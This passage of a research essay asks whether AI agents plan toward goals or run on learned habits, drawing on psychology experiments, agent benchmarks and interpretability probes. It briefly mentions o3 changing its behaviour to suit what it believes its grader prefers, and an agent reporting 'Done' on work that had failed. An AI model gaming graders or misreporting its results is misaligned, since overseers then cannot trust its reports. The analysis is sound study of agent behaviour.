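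Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. He said AI companies work to reduce the total without paying attention to its make-up. He would also prefer the nearly perfect model whose errors are mostly variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary from copy to copy.

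On model size, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings shown in one figure. But one of those two is a survey in which people rated the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations, so it measured opinions rather than errors. The other is the experiment with small networks. The results for language models are mixed. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this in their revised summary, where they describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and call the rise in incoherence with length their most robust finding.

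Another commenter thought that even the rise with length was trivial, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and the measure counts such a mistake as bias. For example, GPT-5's results varied on a third of METR's two-hour tasks. If it succeeded half the time on those, and each task is scored as a pass or a fail, its incoherence would be only about 17%, because most of its failures were on tasks it never completed. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model fails consistently at long tasks.

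### Planners that vary and habits that don't

Even a perfect measure of error incoherence would not distinguish a skill bundle from a bounded optimizer. The planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draws a random search budget before each plan. In the maze with locked doors, it might search far enough on one attempt to see that it will run out of keys, but stop too early on the next and waste its only key. If it missed the gem in 40% of attempts, its incoherence would be 60%. A habit of opening the first door within reach would waste the key every time, so its incoherence would be 0. By this measure, the planner would look like a hot mess and the habit would look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

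The opposite pairing is just as easy to construct. A planner with a fixed search budget and no randomness repeats its mistakes exactly. A set of learned heuristics gives varied answers if the model picks each word at random from several likely options, as language models usually do. How much the answers vary then depends partly on the temperature setting, which someone outside the model chooses.

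One commenter on LessWrong noted that in some games the ideal player has to be unpredictable. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player picks moves at random, each a third of the time, so a measure that treated any single move as correct would count about two-thirds of that player's choices as errors.

The small networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimizer support the same point. The largest networks imitated it best, yet variance made up a larger share of their remaining error than it did for smaller networks. High incoherence, meaning a large share of error due to variance, is therefore weak evidence that a language model isn't selecting actions by their results. It is about equally likely under both explanations unless each also specifies where the randomness comes from. Loop rates are weak evidence too, since a larger model may loop less often for reasons unrelated to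 having a goal.

The measure also ignores how the actions within one attempt fit together. An agent might pick one of three gems at random at the start of each attempt, then plan carefully and fetch the keys it needs to reach it. If it had been told to collect the blue gem, it would fail two times out of three. Its incoherence would be about a third if the score records only whether it got the blue gem, and higher if the score distinguishes the red gem from the yellow. Neither figure would show that the agent pursued a goal competently in every attempt. One of the researchers said in the LessWrong discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured, and that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are related.

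## Which changes to a task would make the two explanations predict different failures?

Failure statistics fit both explanations, so an experimenter can learn more by changing a feature of the task that should affect a skill bundle but not a bounded optimizer, or the reverse. Psychologists have run experiments like this on rats and people for more than forty years. Two of their best-known tests proved harder to interpret than they first seemed, and the same problems arise with AI agents.

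### Making a reward worthless

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because earlier pellets strengthened that response. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these possibilities with outcome devaluation, a test that makes the result of a trained action worthless and checks whether the action stops. After training the rat, the experimenter gives it pellets away from the lever and makes it ill, so that it no longer wants them. When the rat returns to the lever, it should press less if it was pressing for the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

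The lever must deliver no pellets during this test. If it did, the rat could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two facts it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), rats pressed less for the devalued food after moderate training, so they were selecting the action by its result. After much more training, they kept pressing, as Adams reported in 1982. The same animal can therefore press the same lever for a goal one week and out of habit a few weeks later. A single test shows only what controls one action after a certain amount of practice, not which kind of system the animal is.

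### Five attempts to create a habit

People presumably form habits in the same way, but by 2018 only one experiment had shown this with outcome devaluation. In that experiment, people pressed keys for two kinds of snack and then ate their fill of one. Afterward, those who had trained for three days adjusted their key presses less than those who had trained for one.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students so, and showed the signals again without shocks. Students almost stopped responding to the signal for the disconnected wrist (a drop of 74%) but kept responding to the other (a drop of 2%). The extra practice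 made no reliable difference.

A second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave some people 96 practice trials per signal. In a third, people earned coins marked with symbols until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless, and they had to respond within a second. The last two experiments repeated the one with snacks. Longer training did not make people less flexible in any of the five experiments.

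People probably do have habits. The tests may have been too easy, since anyone told that a wrist is safe can act on that, whatever their foot has learned to do. Longer training in everyday life may also work better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that training through a phone game did produce habits, although the most engaged players tended to stay goal-directed. Another common test changes whether an action produces the reward, rather than what the reward is worth. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test failed to detect habit induction.

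An AI agent that stops an action after being told that the result is worthless may still be acting on habit, because this test may miss habits even in people. An agent that carries on is also hard to interpret, because it may have a strong habit or may never have learned which action leads to which result. In the second case, an optimizer would carry on too.

### When planning looks like habit

A rat can go through devaluation only once or twice, so psychologists wanted a test that would give hundreds of informative choices per person. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-stage task, in which the player first picks A or B. Picking A leads to room *a* 70% of the time and to room *b* otherwise, while B usually leads to room *b*. In the room, the player picks one of two options, each with a chance of paying out that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

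The most informative case is when the player picks A, reaches room *b* by the rarer route and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because a reward followed A. A planner infers that room *b* currently offers a good chance of winning and that B leads there more often, so it switches to B.

Researchers usually fit a model that mixes the two strategies, with a weight of 0 for pure habit and 1 for pure planning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) lists a median weight of 0.39 for the 17 people in the original study and 0.27 for 206 people in a later one. Results like these convinced many psychologists that people mix habit with planning.

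Feher da Silva and Hare began to doubt this when their own version of the task gave results that neither strategy could explain. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a later account for general readers, they recall concluding that participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship, which gave a physical reason for sometimes ending up in the wrong place. The probabilities were the same as in the original task, but the median weight on planning rose to 0.76 with the carpet and 0.79 with the spaceship.

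In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners* (2019), Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that always planned but had a wrong idea of the task. One believed that picking a certain symbol in the first stage was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Another learned four times as fast from results in the expected room as from results in the other. The standard analysis classified both as part planner and part habit learner. They therefore argue that much apparent habit comes from planning with a wrong model of the task.

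Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022), 67 healthy volunteers did a simpler version of the task without being told how it worked. At first, they tended to repeat whichever choice had just been rewarded, as habit learners would. By the third session of 300 trials, only 10 showed clear signs of planning. Models of planners with wrong beliefs fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. But planning increased sharply once the experimenters explained the task's structure.

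The volunteers had learned more about the structure than their choices showed. Even in the first session, they pressed the next key in about 0.4 seconds after the usual transition and 0.5 seconds after the rare one, so at some level they expected the usual transition, but they didn't use that knowledge to choose. An agent could fail in the same way if its notes or network contain a fact that doesn't affect its next action.

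### When habit looks like planning

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take learned rules for planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a version of the task in which one room gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped occasionally. One of their agents did not predict where A or B would lead. It learned by trial and error which choice tended to be rewarded after each combination of room and result, which gave it fixed rules such as "after a reward in room *b*, choose B".

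In the informative case, where the player picks A, lands in room *b* and wins, an agent following this rule then picks B, as a planner would. The usual analysis classed the agent as a planner. A second agent, which tracked which room was currently better and had a fixed response to each possibility, also looked like a planner. Both won more often than an ordinary habit learner, so any subject with enough practice has a reason to acquire such rules. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that even simple habits can be misleading if the task design is slightly flawed.

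One remedy is to swap the links between the first choice and the rooms during the experiment. Once A usually leads to room *b*, the rule "after a win in room *b*, choose B" gives the wrong answer, while a planner that has noticed the swap picks A. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such swaps in an animal task for this reason. It also notes that after long practice, people still appear to plan while doing a distracting second task that normally disrupts planning. Their plans may have turned into rules like those of Akam and colleagues' agents.

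The original task is also flawed because planning hardly helps. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of trials and a habit learner 55.8%, against 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* confirms that planning doesn't improve accuracy in this task. A bounded optimizer that recognized this wouldn't plan, so the analysis would classify it as a habit learner.

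All three problems also arise with AI agents. An experimenter has to find out what the agent believes about the task before treating a persistent response as a habit. Treating a clever response as a plan requires first changing the task so that a memorized rule would give a different answer. The benefit of planning also has to outweigh the resources it uses.

### A devaluation test for an AI agent

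Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. Their interest is in compulsive behaviour in people, which might come from overly strong habits or from weak knowledge of what one's actions lead to. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy for much longer, to earn rewards by giving certain responses to certain cues.
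2. Devalue one reward, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that it is now worthless.
3. Show the cues again without feedback, and count how often each copy still responds for the worthless reward.
4. Ask the agent which response earns which reward.

If strong habits are the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding as before, and it should still know what each response earns. If weak knowledge is the cause, both copies should keep responding to a similar extent and do badly on questions about what each response earns. Schulz and Scheuber would also switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if anyone can find such a part. This should restore the agent's sensitivity to the reward's value only if habit was the cause.

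Language models' training text includes psychology textbooks, so a model could behave like an overtrained rat because it has read how overtrained rats behave. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber use a "told copy", an untrained copy of the agent that receives a description of the training instead of the training itself. If the told copy responds in the same way as the trained agent, the training may have had no effect beyond that of reading the description.

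Nobody has yet reported running this experiment. The silent version of the second step should tell us more about skill bundles, because an agent told that a reward is now worthless may stop only because it has learned to act on such statements. In the silent version, it has to combine two separate experiences, as the rats did. Suppose an agent has learned to compile lists of spare parts because a purchasing program gives it a point for each list. In a separate phase, it works with the purchasing program directly and finds that lists no longer earn points. It then returns to its old job, where no points are displayed. If the agent is an optimizer and has learned both facts, it should stop compiling lists, provided that compiling them takes effort it could spend on something else.

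Some existing results come close to such a devaluation test, because they show how a system responds when an action's value changes. When researchers changed what o3 believed about its grader's preferences, the late version of the model changed its behaviour to match. But the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes still fetched a key after they had removed the door it opened, although nobody had told the agent that the key was useless.

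### When the reliable tool stops working

Devaluing a result removes the reason for an action, while blocking a route leaves the reason in place but stops the usual action from working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this idea from a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

In the main experiment, an agent arranges meetings over 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot. All the tools accept the same input and differ only in name and description, but only one group works at a time. The others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B replaces it without announcement. After turn 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways: group B kept working, group A started working again, or group C worked for the first time. Ye split the session again in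 the same way after turn 65.

The branch in which nothing changes is the control. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a drop in performance after turn 40 came from the change or from the length of the session. The table shows how many turns each model completed correctly after the first split, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | Group B keeps working | Group A works again | Group C works for the first time |
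|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to find a group that had never worked before. Gemini failed in 61% of those turns, but it also failed in 20% of turns when nothing had changed, so the change accounts for about two thirds of the 61%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in fewer runs, completed 99% of turns with the new group.

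The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek and Gemini had usually settled on group B before the change, and in the runs where they had, they went back to it almost every time they missed group C. This pattern, called perseveration, is the classic sign of a habit that continues after it stops being useful. MiMo had settled on group B in only 2 of its 16 runs, so it had little to unlearn. It failed because it had never worked out which group was reliable.

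GPT-5.5 seems rigid by Ye's main score, but it usually adapted well enough to get the work done. The score multiplies together the shares of calls that go to the group of tools that works after each change. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 because it kept calling other groups as well, though it usually included the right one. Extra calls carried no penalty, so calling several groups was a reasonable way to deal with tools that might fail, and an optimizer would have little reason to raise this score.

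Ye then added an instruction to stay with the tool that last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo's and Gemini's hardly changed. DeepSeek could evidently switch when told to. But the instruction is itself a simple heuristic that solves the task, so following it doesn't require working out consequences. A more informative failure message, saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, made little difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried it in only a few runs.

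One transcript suggests why DeepSeek may not have looked further. When its usual tools failed, it noted "All failed", took a free slot from a time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and finished with "Done". It did much the same for the next 25 turns. The verifier counted these turns as failures, but the agent saw no sign of trouble except the failure message, and it had produced a plausible email. Either a habit or an optimizer that thought the email was good enough would produce this behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter could have the user reject each email that gives a wrong time. An optimizer should then start trying the unused tools.

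### Restoring a missing resource

If an optimizer fails because it lacks something, providing what it lacks should help. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory measurements to find the best of many candidates, including real protein variants. Each measurement was noisy, so the models had to divide the budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three models spent most of it on retests.

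The three models had run short of new candidates worth trying, although their repeated tests look like a loop. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, the models repeated fewer tests, and two of them made much better final choices on the protein data. That fits an optimizer short of ideas, but it also fits a bundle of heuristics in which seeing a list of options triggers choosing from it. A useful control would be a list of the same length containing only candidates the model had already tested, which should encourage choosing from the list without supplying new ideas.

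Researchers can run a similar test on memory by editing an agent's stored notes and checking whether its actions change accordingly. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a strict version, in which researchers alter the reasons or memories stored with an agent, work out in advance which of six actions should follow, and hide that answer from the agent. They score only the action it takes, so a model gets no credit for a fluent explanation. An agent that repeats a failed action even though its notes clearly record the failure probably isn't failing for lack of memory.

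Higher stakes should also matter to an optimizer, because a bigger prize justifies more work. People seem to adjust in this way. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of a task guide how far people rely on planning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a direct test of seven language models. Each model wrote the same piece twice, such as an essay or a grant proposal, from prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. For example, success might save lives in one country or in another that the model valued more. Judges who did not know the consequences then compared the two pieces.

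The paper found a gap between the outcomes models prefer and how well they work to achieve them. This counts against the idea that those preferences are goals guiding the models' effort. It is weaker evidence against optimization in general, because a model may not believe that its essay will save anyone, or it may already write every essay as well as it can. A fairer test would use a task where extra effort clearly improves the result and the model can see the consequences.

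### Looking ahead from outside the model

More computation should help an optimizer that fails for lack of it, but extra turns don't help an agent that uses them to repeat its first idea. *Failing to Explore* (2026) varied how many times language models could interact with several search tasks. In one, they looked for the highest point of a hidden landscape. The researchers examined the runs of one small model, which often found a minor peak early and stayed close to it for most of its remaining turns. Simple programs that explored first and then focused on the best spot beat the models at every interaction limit.

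Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, changed how agents choose their next step. Their main task is to answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the university where the director studied. Each network is certain to contain a route to the answer. At every step, an ordinary agent scores the available moves and takes the one that looks best. Wang and colleagues compared this with a method called FLARE, which makes the agent look ahead:

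1. The model proposes a few possible moves.
2. The software simulates routes that start with these moves, three moves deep by default. It favours moves with a high value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)), where *Q* is how well the move has done so far, *n* is how often the software has tried it and *N* is the total number of tries. The second term gives neglected moves a chance.
3. The model compares whole routes and scores them, and the software passes each score back to the moves that led there.
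4. The agent makes the best first move, then starts again from its new position.

The tests included traps, which are opening moves that look best at first but lead to bad outcomes. The ordinary agent fell into them 55.6% of the time, and the agent with FLARE did so 17.8% of the time. After a first mistake, the ordinary agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and the agent with FLARE in 29.7%. An agent that kept several promising routes open without looking ahead fell into the traps more often (71.9%), because each route still had to look good from the start.

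The methods did equally well when the researchers made every agent start with the correct move, and all of them failed when the first move was a trap. So the ordinary agent could finish the task from a good start. With FLARE, most of the remaining failures came from loops, stopping too soon and exploring too little.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning one step at a time is not planning, and support this with a proof. Suppose an agent's scoring rule prefers move *x* to move *y*. It is always possible to construct an environment in which *x* leads to no reward and *y* leads to an arbitrarily large one, so the agent's loss has no upper limit. The proof holds only if the scores ignore what comes later in that environment. A score that correctly estimated a move's long-term value would lead to the best choice without any further look-ahead. The same construction also works against a planner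 that looks three moves ahead, if the reward comes on the fourth move.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model had no planner or one that looked too few steps ahead, because a planner that looks only one step ahead makes the same choices as a system that doesn't plan. The software also did much of the planning by keeping track of the routes and passing information about later results back to the first move. The combined system therefore selects actions by their results, regardless of how the model chooses on its own. The experiment does show that the model could judge whole routes better than it chose single moves, so it had useful knowledge that it didn't use when acting normally. In the Sokoban experiments, by contrast, extra thinking time improved plans that the network made itself.

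Traps that take different numbers of moves to cause harm could show whether an agent has no planner or has one that doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a bad first move causes harm after two, four or eight moves. A planner that looks three moves ahead would avoid the two-move trap and fall into the others, but with more thinking time it should avoid the four-move trap too. An agent without a planner would avoid traps that resemble ones in its training, however many moves they take, and fall into unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as questions needed more steps, but that could also happen because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

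Training may reduce the need for outside help such as FLARE. On simulated household chores, an agent with a standard prompt succeeded 61.3% of the time and one with FLARE 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. Its training could have taught it to look ahead, or given it good habits for household chores. Testing it on chores that reward the opposite of those habits would help distinguish these explanations.

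### Unfamiliar games

The broadest change is to give an agent a task it has never seen. A skill bundle should do badly far from its training, while an optimizer should explore, work out the rules and then use them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to create this situation with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve all the games, and leading models scored under 1%.

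Later results weakened this gap as evidence for skill bundles, though in March it could reasonably have been considered strong evidence. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to results collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. Changing the software around the model removed its remaining failures, so those failures don't show that the model lacked the ability to solve the games.

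How strongly these scores favour an optimizer depends on what the models were trained on in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an optimizer has a 0.5 probability of reaching 70%, and a bundle of heuristics with no training on similar games has a 0.05 probability. The score then favours the optimizer by 10 to 1, which would raise the probability of the optimizer explanation from 50% to 91%. If developers had instead trained the models on thousands of similar games, a bundle could contain well-practised routines for pressing each button once, watching what moves and looking for a goal. If that training raised the two probabilities of reaching 70% to 0.6 and 0.4, the score would favour the optimizer by only 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the optimizer explanation would rise from 50% to only 60%.

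An ability learned from similar games can still be real. A routine for finding out how an unknown game works is already quite general, and training on enough different games might turn it into the kind of process that defines an optimizer. A single score can't show how far this has gone, so it would help to measure how performance changes as games become less like those in training. Researchers could train copies of a model on games with one kind of rule, such as moving objects, and test them on games with another, such as trading or hidden timers. A bundle of heuristics should lose most of its advantage on the new games, while an optimizer should keep much of it, though it might need more moves to learn the rules.

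### Predictions for six changes

The table lists what each explanation predicts for an agent that has already failed at a task or settled into a routine. The predictions are most useful if researchers apply several changes to the same agent, because a learned rule that behaves like an optimizer under one change will often stop doing so under another.

| Change to the task | A bounded optimizer should | A skill bundle should | Main confound | Has anyone run it? |
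|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devalued result | Stop the action without needing new feedback | Carry on, especially after long training | The agent may not know what the action earns, or may stop only because a sentence told it to | Not in full; Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a design |
| Blocked route | Try other routes, including unused ones, if failure costs it something | Retry the old route or other familiar ones | A learned rule such as "switch after an error" also finds the new route | Yes, by Ye, though agents saw little cost to failing |
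| Altered surface wording | Perform about equally well if the wording gives the same information | Do better or worse depending on how familiar the wording is | New wording may suggest different rules or a different goal | Yes; Molinaro and colleagues found a large effect of a new story, Arghal and colleagues no significant effect of rotating a grid |
| More computation | Make fewer short-sighted choices, avoiding shallow traps first | Change little | Extra text may trigger other learned skills, or outside software may do the planning | In part; in Sokoban with the network's own thinking, and by Wang and colleagues with an outside planner |
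| Higher stakes | Work harder where effort improves the result | Change little, unless urgent wording triggers a learned response | The agent may not believe the stakes, or may already be doing its best | Yes, for pieces of writing, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* |
| Restored memory | Use the record to avoid repeating failures | Repeat them with the record in view | The record may also hint at the answer | In part; Karim and Keon supplied lists of untried options |

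## Can looking inside the network settle what behaviour leaves open?

Each of these changes has a confound, usually that some learned rule would produce the same behaviour as a plan. Researchers with a copy of the network can also examine the calculation that leads to an action, by recording the network's internal activity, comparing it between tasks and changing it while the network runs. This has worked best on narrow skills. In one case it revealed a collection of heuristics, and in another a network that builds and revises plans.

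### Arithmetic from many rough rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. The models might have learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn, or memorized the answers. The study covers four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B.

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on one sum, then on another, such as 21 + 17, and copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first. A component mattered if this moved the model's answer towards the answer to the second sum. A few components carried the numbers to the end of the prompt, and neurons (single units whose activity is one number) in the later half of the network then produced the answer. About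 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to get the sums right.

The team then charted which arithmetic problems activated each of these neurons. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when the digits followed a certain pattern or when the two numbers were equal. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such simple rule.

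Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. As a simplified example, suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of the numbers it promotes, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

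If the model works this way, removing a heuristic should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The remaining heuristics often still favoured the right number. Accuracy on a sum fell far more when they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to it than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't.

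The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. The researchers compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, expecting too few heuristics to apply to the ones it got wrong. Slightly more applied to those than to the sums it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less. This small difference only partly explains why the model fails on one sum and succeeds on another.

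### Rules or an algorithm?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models and a newer Llama, and described something closer to an algorithm. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, each number is 36 degrees further round than the last, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the number's size supply the rest of the answer.

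When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activity for a number with the values this scheme predicts, the model could use those values nearly as well as the original activity. However, the researchers could not isolate the step in which a model combines the angles. They also suspect that models, especially Llama, use this method alongside several others.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 also responds to one position on the circle of 10. Many such neurons may look like separate rules when examined one at a time but like an algorithm when examined together. So even in this well-studied case, it is debatable whether the model's arithmetic is a collection of learned responses.

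Failures can depend on a question's wording. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as formulas, word problems and Python code. The largest model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% as formulas and 65% as word problems. A single compact set of neurons did much of the calculation in all three formats, which is some evidence against separate rules for each.

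When a model failed in one format, the team copied in the activity of these shared neurons from a successful run in another. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the successful run had already computed the answer, the copied activity may have carried that answer over rather than repaired the calculation. Still, since the formats share neurons, a model that succeeds with one wording and fails with another doesn't necessarily have a separate skill for each.

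None of this shows that language models choose their actions by heuristics. A person carrying out a careful plan can still recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out. And an agent that can run code doesn't need to do arithmetic this way.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network of the same type as the one that paces in circles before pushing a box. It learned Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a planning procedure or a simulator of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

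To look for plans, the researchers trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the network's activity did much worse, so the network had already computed predictions of its future moves.

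The combined predictions for all the squares traced routes for the player and the boxes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, the routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. In some levels, an early route was blocked and the network replaced it with a longer one, or it switched a box to a different target. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from such examples, though the later study of the pacing network's connections found a mechanism that weakens blocked routes.

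Bush and colleagues next tested whether the plans influence what the network does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then added two patterns from the probes to the network's activity. The first meant "never" and went on squares along the short route. The second marked the direction of the first step or push on the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

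| Layer they changed | Player took the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box took the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance can push the network off its usual route, so the fair comparison is between neighbouring columns. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, and the network supplied the rest. This is hard to explain if each position triggers a move, because the board was the same and only the internal plan had changed.

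The researchers also saved a copy of the network every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. Copies in which the probes could read plans more accurately tended to gain more solved levels from extra computation before moving. This correlation would be weak evidence alone, since many abilities improve together during training. It adds to the evidence from the interventions because it links the plans to a benefit that a planner should get from more computation. The network also formed plans in levels unlike those in its training, including levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appeared or vanished during play.

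### Foraging without a built-in model of the world

Behaviour that looks planned is weaker evidence of planning when nobody has edited the supposed plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time. They had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and each food patch ran low as they used it. The researchers gave them a memory but no separate component for simulating what would happen next (an explicit world model).

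In a new landscape, the agents first explored in widening loops, then went directly back to food patches they had found. They preferred patches where they had seen more food and eaten less, and avoided those where they had met predators. A network without memory did much worse. A simple statistical model could use an agent's network activity at one moment to predict its position 50 to 100 steps later better than chance.

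That prediction worked only for agents that were also trained to report their current position. For agents without this training, the prediction was no better than chance, and they also did worse in large landscapes. So an internal record of position seems useful to the agents, but that record isn't necessarily a plan. If an agent knows where it is and habitually returns to the same few patches, an observer can predict roughly where it will be later. A test closer to the one in Sokoban would be to change the record and check whether the agent goes to a different patch.

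### A language model's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues combined tests on their altered grids, including the one with a useless key, with probes inside GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a marked square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes. On average, the model chose an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest, and 67% in the densest mazes.

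Those mistakes could mean that the model wasn't consistently pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the grid. To find out which, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from activity recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70% to 75% of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

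The researchers then worked out the best steps on this blurred map. Of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the map. Beyond the behavioural results, the probes showed that many of the mistakes may have been sensible steps given what the model had registered about the grid.

The map probably explains fewer than 58% of the mistakes. In an open area, two of the four possible steps are often equally good, so even an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look correct by luck. The share of mistakes that looked correct on the map was 88% on sparse grids, where this happens most, and 37% in the densest mazes. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's steps slightly better than the map did (87% against 83%). Repeating the analysis with maps from unrelated grids would show how much of the 58% is luck.

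Arghal and colleagues also used a second probe to read the model's next ten steps all at once. The probe got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. But it predicted longer sequences less accurately after the reasoning than before, when it got the first five steps right 7.3% of the time. Accuracy in reading the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. They think that reasoning may shift the model's activity away from the overall layout and towards the next step.

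The 7.3% is poor evidence of a five-step plan, even though random guessing would get five steps right only 0.1% of the time. An agent crossing a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose the probe could read only the first step, and the model repeated its previous step 65% of the time (an invented figure). Using the probe's first guess for all five steps would then be right 7.4% of the time (0.415 × 0.65^4).

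Editing the activity gave less clear results than in Sokoban. The researchers copied in activity from a run in which the player or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they copied every layer at once. Copying a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The probes therefore found information related to the model's behaviour, but nobody has shown that the model uses it in the form the probes detect.

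### Words chosen in advance

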